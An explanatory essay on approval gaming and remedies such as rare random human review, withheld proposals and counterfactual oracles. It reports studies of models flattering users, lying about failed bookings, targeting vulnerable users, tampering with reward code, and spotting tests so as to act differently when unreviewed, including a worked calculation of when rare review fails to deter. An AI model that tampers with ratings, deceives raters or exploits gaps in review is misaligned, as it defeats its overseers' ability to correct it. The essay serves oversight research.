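# Counterfactual, decoupled and idealized overseers as remedies for approval gaming

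## How an action can influence its own rating

Approval gaming is getting high ratings in ways other than doing what a well-informed rater would want. Developers train many AI systems on ratings. A person, or a program standing in for people, scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Good work raises the score, but so can flattery, hiding a mistake, or tampering with the software that stores the score.

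Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an action from influencing its own rating. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a human operator scores only a small random sample of decisions. Counterfactual oracles are question-answering systems that are scored only on answers nobody reads. Decoupled approval collects a rating for one action while the system carries out another, and approval by foresight has the overseer judge an action by its expected effects, without waiting for the real ones. Other proposals replace the rater with a hypothetical one who reflects at length, or give a real rater help from AI.

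### Ratings, overseers and approval

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers collect human preferences as a proxy for the quality of a chatbot's reply because nobody can write down a formula for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate example responses written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers a prompt, one or more reward signals score the answer, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score every answer in a long training run, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human score and use its predictions instead.

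The overseer is the person, group or procedure whose judgement of an action counts as its rating, such as paid annotators or users who press a thumbs-up button. Approval is the overseer's rating of an action as a whole, including its expected later effects. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval through preference. If δ(s, a) is the approval of action a in situation s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) whenever the overseer would rather see the agent take a₁ than a₂ in that situation.

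Unlike approval, ordinary reward in reinforcement learning depends on what happens at each step, and the agent has to add up the rewards over time. An assistant that books flights would earn its reward when the traveller arrived. With approval, the overseer would rate the choice of flight itself and would have to weigh the risk of a missed connection at that point. Because the overseer has already considered the later consequences, the developer can use myopic optimization, which trains each action only on its own immediate rating.

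An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects the overseer to rate highest. Uesato and colleagues trace the idea to a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An assistant that pursues outcomes might cancel every meeting if told to keep a calendar free of conflicts. An approval-directed assistant would do so only if it expected its owner to rate the cancellations highly. This approach is attractive because the owner need not state a final goal correctly in advance, but it makes the assistant's behavior depend entirely on the ratings.

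### What training rewards and what the trained system pursues

Analyzing a training procedure can show what it rewards, which is a separate question from what the trained system comes to pursue. Uesato and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a random process, then ask in which direction the average update moves the system and where the process settles if it runs forever. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask when tampering becomes an instrumental goal. In their usage, an event is an instrumental goal only if the agent can cause it and it raises the reward that the agent observes.

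Neither analysis settles what happens inside the trained system. Suppose that flattering replies earn an assistant better scores. Training might produce a plain habit of flattery, or a system that works out what each rater likes, or one that aims at the score itself. All of these could behave alike during training and diverge later, for example when a chance to edit the score turns up. (In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), models that had learned to flatter did, on rare occasions, go on to rewrite their own reward code.)

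The word "reward" can also cause confusion. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, announcing their work on tampering, object to the common remark "but the agent maximized its given reward function", which they think typically assumes the wrong framing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. An agent that interferes with the channel carrying that number can raise the observed reward even if the designers wrote a faultless reward function. If the designers treated this as a badly specified goal, they would try to fix the reward function instead of the channel.

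### Five ways for a rating to go wrong

Consider a personal assistant, an AI agent that arranges travel and answers mail, and whose owner scores it after each task.

*Influence by execution* occurs when carrying out an action changes the overseer, the rating channel or the facts before the action's own rating arrives. For example, the assistant might edit the survey form so that every answer registers as five stars. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, meaning the code that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information that the function receives about the world. Both count as influence by execution if they take effect in time to change the action's own score.

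With *influence by description*, what the overseer sees or hears about the action misleads, persuades or pressures them. For example, the assistant might propose a non-refundable ticket and call it a "flexible saver fare". This can happen before the assistant buys anything, so asking for the rating before the purchase would prevent influence by execution, but the overseer would still see the misleading label.

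*Influence by history* works more slowly, because past actions change the overseer who judges later ones. After months of small reassurances, for example, the owner gives top marks out of habit. This damage can build up even if no single reassurance raises its own score. Uesato and colleagues open their paper with such a case, an assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

Two further faults involve no influence on the intended overseer. In *honest error*, the overseer misjudges an action without being influenced, and the agent benefits by choosing it. For example, the owner praises a tidy itinerary and overlooks a connection too short to catch. Such errors matter even when they are rare. If an owner overrates one plan in a thousand, an agent that compares a thousand plans by expected rating will tend to pick that one. With a *substituted rater*, someone other than the intended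 overseer determines the rating, or the agent believes so. For example, a thief with the owner's password fills in the survey, and the assistant starts trying to please the thief.

### Approval gaming in practice

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff were changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the effect. On Monday they began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

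The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI made this assessment of its own changes within days and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

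The failure of the checks is clearer. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and appeared to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had encouraged. In a chat, the reply is both the action and all the user sees of it, so influence by execution and influence by description coincide when the user reads a flattering reply and then rates it.

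Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's behaviour departed from OpenAI's published specification, but we cannot tell from the episode whether the model had a goal of pleasing people or had only picked up a manner that pleased them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model conversed with the users, a second language model supplied thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, and an update favoured the approved conversations. The rounds continued until the ratings levelled off. The 28 scenarios had about 128,000 different openings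 and fell into four groups: therapy-like talk, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenarios, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the assistant lower ratings when it admitted the error, and the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice scenarios, users who went ahead with a harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more generously, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it is still a good example of influence by history within a single conversation.

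The most troubling result came from therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, and gave them backgrounds that implied gullibility or dependence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their destructive plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. This earned higher ratings than treating all users alike would, because encouraging everyone would lower the ratings from the other 98%, and giving everyone sound advice would miss the higher ratings available from the 2%.

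Adding standard safety data, even at up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harm in therapy-like conversations, though it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations before training helped in several settings. In the booking scenarios, however, it stopped the model from lying about success but left it steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but they do not treat this reasoning as a reliable record of what drove its behavior.

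No real person took part in any of this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap by reporting a live trial at Meta. Users of its chatbot could attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply, and did so for roughly one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the heart, then used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

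The model's tone became "more positive and bubbly", and the reward models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Under heavy optimization, the model also began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so a warm goodbye can prompt a heart without improving anything that came before it. This is a mild form of approval gaming that arose from real people's ratings, but the trial did not test for the targeted deception that Williams and colleagues found.

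*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed real conversations with a language model and found that those flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. The study didn't train a model on those ratings, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how a model would respond to it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The pattern held even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

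Not all flattery comes from training on ratings, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models, using three benchmarks for each. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The stage before it, in which models imitate example answers, had already brought sycophancy to at least 92% of its level after preference training. The models had only three to eight billion parameters and learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies, so the result is little evidence about training on live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it does give a reason not to treat sycophancy alone as proof of approval gaming.

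*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests a formal explanation for why the effect might appear in some cases and not others. In its analysis, whether optimization makes agreement more or less common depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and receiving a high learned reward, calculated over the model's replies before this training. If a share p of those replies endorse the belief, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between replies that endorse it and replies that do not. Optimization makes agreement more common when raters' bias has led the reward model to score endorsing replies higher on average, but it need not do so if the gap is absent or reversed. Yang and colleagues' mixed results are compatible with this, although they did not measure the gap.

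### Four actions and their scores

The faults are easier to compare in a small example with invented figures, in which the assistant has to prepare its owner's tax return and can do one of four things. The quick rating is what the owner would give after a brief look, before any tampering or persuasion has taken effect.

| Action | Quick rating | Rating after long reflection | Effect if it happens before the score goes on record |
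|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.8 | None |
| Polished but faulty work | 0.9 | 0.3 | None |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 0 | Adds 5 to whatever score comes next |
| Self-praise | 0.1 | 0 | Adds 4, but only to scores for self-praise |

Polished but faulty work might be a neat tax return that omits some income. The owner misses the omission at a glance but finds it on reflection, so this is a case of honest error. Tampering alters the rating software. Self-praise persuades the owner that the assistant deserves a high mark for praising itself, without changing the owner's view of anything else. Uesato and colleagues use the term self-aggrandizing for actions like this, which specifically raise their own ratings.

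In ordinary approval training, the assistant carries out an action and is then scored on it. Uesato and colleagues show that such training favours the action with the largest sum of true approval, δ(s, a), and expected corruption, which is the amount the action's effects are expected to add to the recorded score. Honest work scores 0.7, polished work 0.9, and self-praise 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. Tampering scores highest, at 0.1 + 5 = 5.1, although the owner, if asked beforehand, would have rated it lowest, tied with self-praise. Tampering can raise the score of any action, while self-praise raises only its own, but this difference doesn't matter here because the action being scored is always the one just carried out.

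Training would move toward tampering from the start. If the untrained assistant chooses each action a quarter of the time, its average score is (0.7 + 0.9 + 5.1 + 4.1) / 4 = 2.7. The policy gradient, a standard training method, strengthens actions that score above the average and weakens those that score below it, so the first updates make both kinds of real work less likely. Self-praise becomes more likely until the average passes 4.1, and then the updates weaken it too. This assumes that the assistant can tamper and tries it at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce an action the assistant never takes.

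Myopic optimization does not fix the scheme, because the extra 5 arrives in the immediate score, but it does remove the agent's reward for going out of its way to reach an opportunity to influence its rating. Uesato and colleagues saw both effects in a simulated world where an agent collected apples and its approval score was stored in a physical device that it could move. Myopic agents trained on ordinary approval gathered apples as intended until their route brought them to the device, then threw it and went back to gathering apples.

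## Human review of a small random sample of decisions

Tampering scored 5.1 in the example because the owner rated each action after the assistant had carried it out. One possible remedy is to review far fewer decisions, so that the assistant seldom has a rating to corrupt. In Paul Christiano's scheme, counterfactual oversight, a person reviews only a tiny random share of decisions, and the system makes every decision according to how it expects the person would judge it in a review.

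Christiano was looking for a less demanding alternative to constant supervision. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* starts from three familiar arrangements for machines that trade assets, run heavy equipment or fight wars: the machine acts alone, it does what a person tells it, or it acts while a person watches and overrides it when necessary. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the person is almost never present and the machine acts on a prediction of what they would have said.

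### From the coin toss to the action

Each time the system needs human feedback on a decision, it goes through three steps.

1. It tosses a biased coin. In Christiano's example heads comes up 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 tosses.
2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody.
3. In both cases, it predicts the feedback that the person would eventually give if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction as if the person had really given it.

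Suppose the personal assistant receives an invoice that looks slightly wrong. It predicts that its owner, given the invoice and an afternoon to think, would want to query it. So the assistant queries the invoice, whether or not this decision is selected for human review.

The occasional real reviews give the predictor something definite to predict. Christiano suggests that a more capable predictor might not need them, because it could work out what a particular person would say if the developers had trained that person for the job. He conservatively assumes that the reviews are needed.

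If a person reviews one in every 100,000 decisions and spends an hour on each review, oversight takes an average of only 0.036 seconds of human time per decision. The machine can act within seconds even if the reviewer takes hours, and the reviewer could be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme case, a whole democracy.

If the feedback takes the form of a rating R, the system in situation s chooses the action a that maximizes

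E[R | s, a, H],

where H is the event that the coin comes up heads. This is the expected rating given that a review takes place. The probability of heads, p, does not appear in it. Even if unreviewed decisions counted as zero, every action's expected rating would be p × E[R | s, a, H], and multiplying all the scores by the same p leaves their order unchanged. An agent that faces review once in 100,000 decisions therefore ranks its options exactly as it would if it faced review every time. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* reaches the same result through training. Decisions without a score never enter the labelled training data, so the learner in effect assumes that a score will follow.

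### Why the learner must not foresee the toss

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the scheme as a strict form of ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect examples, label them, train a system and then deploy it. This can go wrong if conditions change from those in the examples, or if the examples contain coincidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, and training continues on those. Each case is selected after the system has made its decision.

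The benefit follows from a short calculation. Let x stand for everything that the learner can observe when it decides. If it cannot predict the coin, then P(H | x) = p for every x, and Bayes' rule gives

P(x | H) = P(H | x) P(x) / P(H) = p P(x) / p = P(x).

Because cases are chosen for review at random, reviewed cases have the same mix of features as cases in general, and the learner has no cue that would let it behave well only under review. If its average performance is good on reviewed cases, it is good on the others too, apart from sampling luck. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee. He doubts that anyone would need a cryptographically secure random number generator to obtain it in practice. He thinks the strict version matters because it shows that a solution requiring fairly few resources exists even for extreme cases.

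But the guarantee covers only what the learner sees before it decides, not what happens between the decision and the rating, which is when influence by execution takes place. If a learner tampers whenever a review follows, the guarantee implies that it also tampers when no review follows.

### Scoring an action late, or scoring it and holding it back

In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, the feedback can arrive long after the decision, when the system may well have carried out the action. A prediction of that feedback has to include any effect the action has on the reviewer or the rating software. For the assistant preparing a tax return, the expected ratings given a review are therefore the same as under ordinary approval training, and tampering still has the highest, at 5.1.

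The assistant acts on the same prediction every time, so it tampers in every round, including the 99,999 in 100,000 in which nobody gives a rating and tampering gains it nothing. A more accurate model of the review makes this worse because it predicts the corrupted 5.1 more reliably.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a different scheme, in which the system never carries out an action that has been scored. The system usually carries out what the learner proposes, but with small probability it first sends the proposal to a second learner, which may challenge it. If the second learner does not challenge the proposal, the system carries it out and the first learner receives no score. If the second learner does challenge it, a human operator scores a description of the proposal, and the system discards the proposal and asks the first learner for a new one.

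This removes the bonus for tampering. A proposal to edit the rating software has no effect until it is carried out, so it gets the 0.1 that the owner would give it beforehand. Self-praise also falls to 0.1, honest work stays at 0.7, and polished but faulty work scores highest at 0.9. These figures assume that no earlier action has changed the owner or the software. Earlier tampering would raise all four scores by 5 without changing their order, but earlier self-praise would raise only the score for self-praise.

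Withholding the action removes influence by execution. Rare review without withholding leaves tampering at 5.1, while withholding lowers it to 0.1 at any sampling rate. Sampling is still useful because a system that withheld every action would never file a tax return. With sampling, nearly all actions go ahead and a few are withheld only to produce scores. Sampling also leaves time for slower, more careful review, which might catch the missing income in the polished return.

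Withholding a proposal does not work as a veto, however. After the operator gives it a low score, the same learner, with at most one more training update, proposes a replacement, which the system will most likely carry out without review. The low score makes similar proposals less likely in future, but the replacement could still be the same bad action.

Late scores could also come from someone other than the intended rater. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates Christiano's sampling idea, raises the possibility that a predictor predicts a hostile agent will take control of its training signal and starts to serve that agent. Withholding proposals does not protect against this, because the hostile agent could score a withheld proposal as easily as one the system had carried out.

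### How rare review can become

Christiano gives two reasons to keep the chance of review above zero. Reviewers lose their skill if they step in only once a century, and the predictor needs data. He considers the first a weak constraint because it applies to each reviewer, not each machine. One operator could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. If 1,000 machines each made 1,000 decisions daily, his rate of 0.001% would produce about ten reviews a day.

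The more the predictor already understands, the less data it needs. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen any reviews of similar plans. A sophisticated system could use similar indirect evidence, but a weak one might need regular reviews, although many similar machines could share the results.

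These points concern how well the system learns on average. Detecting rare failures is much harder. Suppose the first 300 reviews in the warehouse, a month's worth, find no failures. The 95% confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million decisions a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the operator would need about three million reviews without a failure. At Christiano's rate of one review per 100,000 decisions, the machines would make 300 billion decisions over that period.

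OpenAI has met the same limit in practice with a method that samples real conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI adds that a million samples are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations (the chance of including one is a little under 10%), and it still uses adversarial tests for such cases.

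Some failures cause harm the first time they happen. If an assistant habitually wipes old backups and each wipe has a 0.001% chance of review, it will on average make 99,999 unreviewed wipes before a reviewer sees one, and training can correct the habit only after that. Christiano accepts the general point in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, writing that feedback can repair the evaluation procedure only for "non-catastrophic problems", since for others even a few failures are too many. Continued training does not remove the delay, because when circumstances change the learner has to wait for new reviews before it can adjust. The post on counterfactual oracles warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly during that period, "possibly in a malign way".

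### Wrong predictions of the reviewer

Because the system nearly always acts on a predicted review, mistakes in the prediction become mistakes in its actions. The Future of Life Institute recommended $50,000 for Christiano to study the scheme, and the project summary described the safety problem as ensuring that the system does not cause harm by incorrectly predicting the human operator. The project's second task was to help the operator judge matters too complex for an unaided person.

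Christiano considers strong and weak predictors separately. With a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have happened under direct human oversight. A weak predictor will make errors that a human would have caught, but Christiano argues that the system will not fail because its preferences differ from its overseer's.

That second claim seems too generous when the system has many options to choose from. Searching for the highest predicted rating tends to select plans that the predictor overrates, even if the predictor has no consistent bias. The same happens with an overseer's honest errors, but here the overseer might have judged the plan correctly. Reviews sample the plans that the system actually chooses, so they will eventually expose an overestimate, but the system may repeat the mistake many thousands of times first.

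Christiano proposes a test for whether a predictor is good enough. Developers would record the circumstances of some decisions, let people deliberate at length, and compare how well the machine and an unaided person predict the conclusions. He thinks that if an autonomous weapon's predictor passed, this kind of human review would be a legitimate answer to the most common human rights objections, though he worries more that such weapons would make killing cheap. As described, the test measures accuracy on recorded decisions, so it might not reveal how the predictor performs on the unusual plans that a system finds when it searches for a high predicted rating.

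### The motive to cut the human out

Christiano writes that all approaches to oversight, including sampling, need the system to "go along with it", because a flexible autonomous system with a motive to remove the human would have many opportunities to do so. The designers must either make removal impossible or, more plausibly, ensure that the system has no such motive. The counterfactual loop does not fundamentally change this. It also adds the predictor to the components that can fail, alongside the communication channel and the reviewer's own understanding. However, Christiano argues that because few decisions need human review, a person can realistically check detailed plans, including those that might cut the person out.

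In the late-scoring version, training gives the system a motive to interfere with the review, because doing so raises the score from 0.9 to 5.1. Withholding removes that reward, but it does not ensure that the trained system cares only about its rating. Rare review is a weak deterrent for a system with other aims. Suppose such a system gains G from a forbidden act if nobody reviews it and loses L if someone does. At Christiano's rate, the system gains on average from the act unless L is at least 99,999 times G. An agent that maximizes E[R | s, a, H] never makes this calculation, because it considers only the case in which the review happens.

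A system with other aims would also benefit from knowing which decisions won't be reviewed. The scheme depends on the system being unable to tell, so it matters how well current models recognize when they are being tested.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

In most safety testing, developers write special test cases, so the design does not guarantee the unpredictability condition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models can exploit this by giving 12 language models transcripts of 413 test interactions and 333 real ones and asking which were tests. The models' AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest release scored highest in each of the three closed model families, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview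 at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83.

The comparison is known to be flawed because the identity of the model that wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judgements. A model can therefore look better or worse at spotting tests depending on where the researchers got their real conversations. Li and colleagues also treat their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because they asked the question outright.

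Models may internally represent the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts, even when they aren't asked about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate the two. The probes worked on all six models in the study, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

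Another measure is how often models mention testing unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in the role of research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, outside its jailbreak tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as on deployment prompts. It cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it.

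Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize an evaluation. OpenAI states that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations in current models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reviews three public incidents. In one, a model recognized the BrowseComp benchmark and exploited that knowledge. In another, models' awareness of the audit helped reduce the behaviour being audited. These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often it occurs in general.

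Tests drawn from real use come much closer to Christiano's condition. In OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, developers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its reply and have the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains that developers sample eligible user messages uniformly and that a grader model rates the new replies, which no user receives. The method combines random sampling with withholding, but OpenAI uses it to test models before release, not to train them. In OpenAI's test of how realistic the conversations looked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation-like, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests.

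A model could use this gap to work out when it is safe to misbehave. Suppose that reviewed cases looked like traditional tests, and that a model flagged all of them along with 5.4% of real traffic. With one review per 100,000 decisions, a flagged case would still have only about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being a review. But the nearly 95% of real traffic that the model didn't flag would contain no reviews, so it could misbehave there without being reviewed. If reviewers sample from real traffic and leave no other trace, the model can't identify any cases that are safe from review.

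A model can still behave differently in a replay than in real use, even when it seldom labels the replay a test. OpenAI used simulated traffic to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. OpenAI's median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5.

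Agents that use tools are harder to sample in this way, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones and repeating real actions can be dangerous. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a discriminator comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model received extra resources, including the relevant code repository and a database of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the discriminator could not tell them apart.

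Souly and colleagues found that realistic surroundings only partly disguise a test. They built an imitation of the coding tool Claude Code and ran it on tasks from their own institute's use of the real tool. When asked to tell an imitation session from a real one shown beside it, most models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the staged opportunities for sabotage in the same imitation still stood out to the models, which often pointed to the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, both unusual in the institute's everyday work.

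Souly and colleagues note that a model's suspicion of being tested would not spoil the results if the same tasks were equally common in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there. But many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A random sample of real decisions will rarely include such work, and when testers stage it instead, the model has a good chance of recognizing the test.

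## Predictors scored only when nobody reads their answers

Tampering scored lower when the action was withheld, because a proposal that nobody carries out cannot alter the rating software. Developers can also hide a forecast from everyone and still check it against what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design the counterfactual oracle, a predictor that is scored only on answers nobody reads.

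An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its designers confine it so that it can affect the world only through its answers, but it might still use an answer to trick, bribe or blackmail the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible output would get the oracle released and that release would bring it the highest reward available.

### Self-confirming predictions

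A forecast can also change the world without containing a plea for release. A self-confirming prediction is one that comes true once people know about it. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the charity to predict the gift. The donor then tears up the cheque and gives one pound less than the charity predicted, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives one pound more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque affects neither answer.

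In a more realistic case from the same post, an owner asks an AI system for next year's profit and gets the answer zero. The owner assumes the system has foreseen some disaster and closes the firm, so the profit is indeed zero.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people adapted to an AI system's predictions. Participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while the system predicted their choices using a fixed policy that they did not know. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, and the gain came where it always predicted two boxes. Because the policy was fixed, the increase came from participants changing their choices. If accuracy had been a training reward, the system would have been rewarded more for moving people toward its predictions.

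### The erasure event

A counterfactual oracle handles each question as follows.

1. The oracle receives a question about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability ε, whether to erase the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
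4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F from a source chosen in advance, and scores the answer against it.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

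The expected reward for an answer is

E[R | o] = P(erased | o) × E[S(F, o) | erased, o].

For this design to work, the draw must be independent of the answer, so that P(erased | o) is always ε. Because nobody reads an erased answer, it must also have no effect on the outcome, so that E[F | erased, o] = E[F | erased]. The best answer is then E[F | erased], the expected outcome in a world where nobody sees the forecast. An answer that would persuade a reader to release the oracle earns no extra reward, since the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

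The independence of the draw matters because the squared-error rule never gives a score above zero. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore do best to avoid erasure and receive a score of zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline profit between 0 and 25, which it earned when nobody saw the forecast. When the public saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company with a baseline of 6, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw but not on published ones. A predictor trained on published forecasts would have settled on 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

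An automatic system must be able to settle the questions without using the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer usefully only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

### A bank run

Suppose 10% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week if they see no forecast. A published forecast of up to 20% reassures people, and only 5% withdraw. A forecast above 20% frightens them, and 90% withdraw. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, in percentage points.

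| Forecast | Withdrawals if published | Squared error if published | Squared error if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 5% | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 6,400 |

An ordinary predictor, scored on published forecasts, gets a perfect score by answering either 5% or 90%. Its score doesn't favour the answer that saves the bank, and a little noise could favour the other one. If withdrawals typically vary by two percentage points in a calm week and by one in a run, the expected squared errors are 4 and 1, so a predictor that maximizes its expected score will forecast the run.

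In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes raise the same worry on a larger scale, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. They think training is somewhat more likely to produce a system that reports its estimates, because this takes less calculation than searching for the best score. Such a system would have no preference between 5% and 90%, but something would still have to determine which it reported.

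The counterfactual oracle answers 10%, the share of depositors who would withdraw without a forecast. Once people read that answer, only 5% withdraw, so the forecast is five points too high, but the oracle did not choose it for its effect on them. The error is harmless here only by luck. If 25% of depositors would have withdrawn without a forecast, the oracle would answer 25%, and publishing that answer would start a bank run. Erasure removes the reward for choosing an answer for its effect on readers, but the answer still affects them.

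Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the system to convey a persuasive message, but it would not prevent the bank run. If the oracle is asked only whether more than 20% will withdraw, either answer would come true once published. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against such questions, where the oracle's answer determines the outcome.

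### An answer about the wrong world

People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, yet the counterfactual answer assumes that nobody will. The main complaint in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) is that reading the answer makes its premise false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The error can be small when readers barely react. A reader who knows how depositors behave can also correct for it, though someone who could predict the reaction to every forecast would have less need of an oracle.

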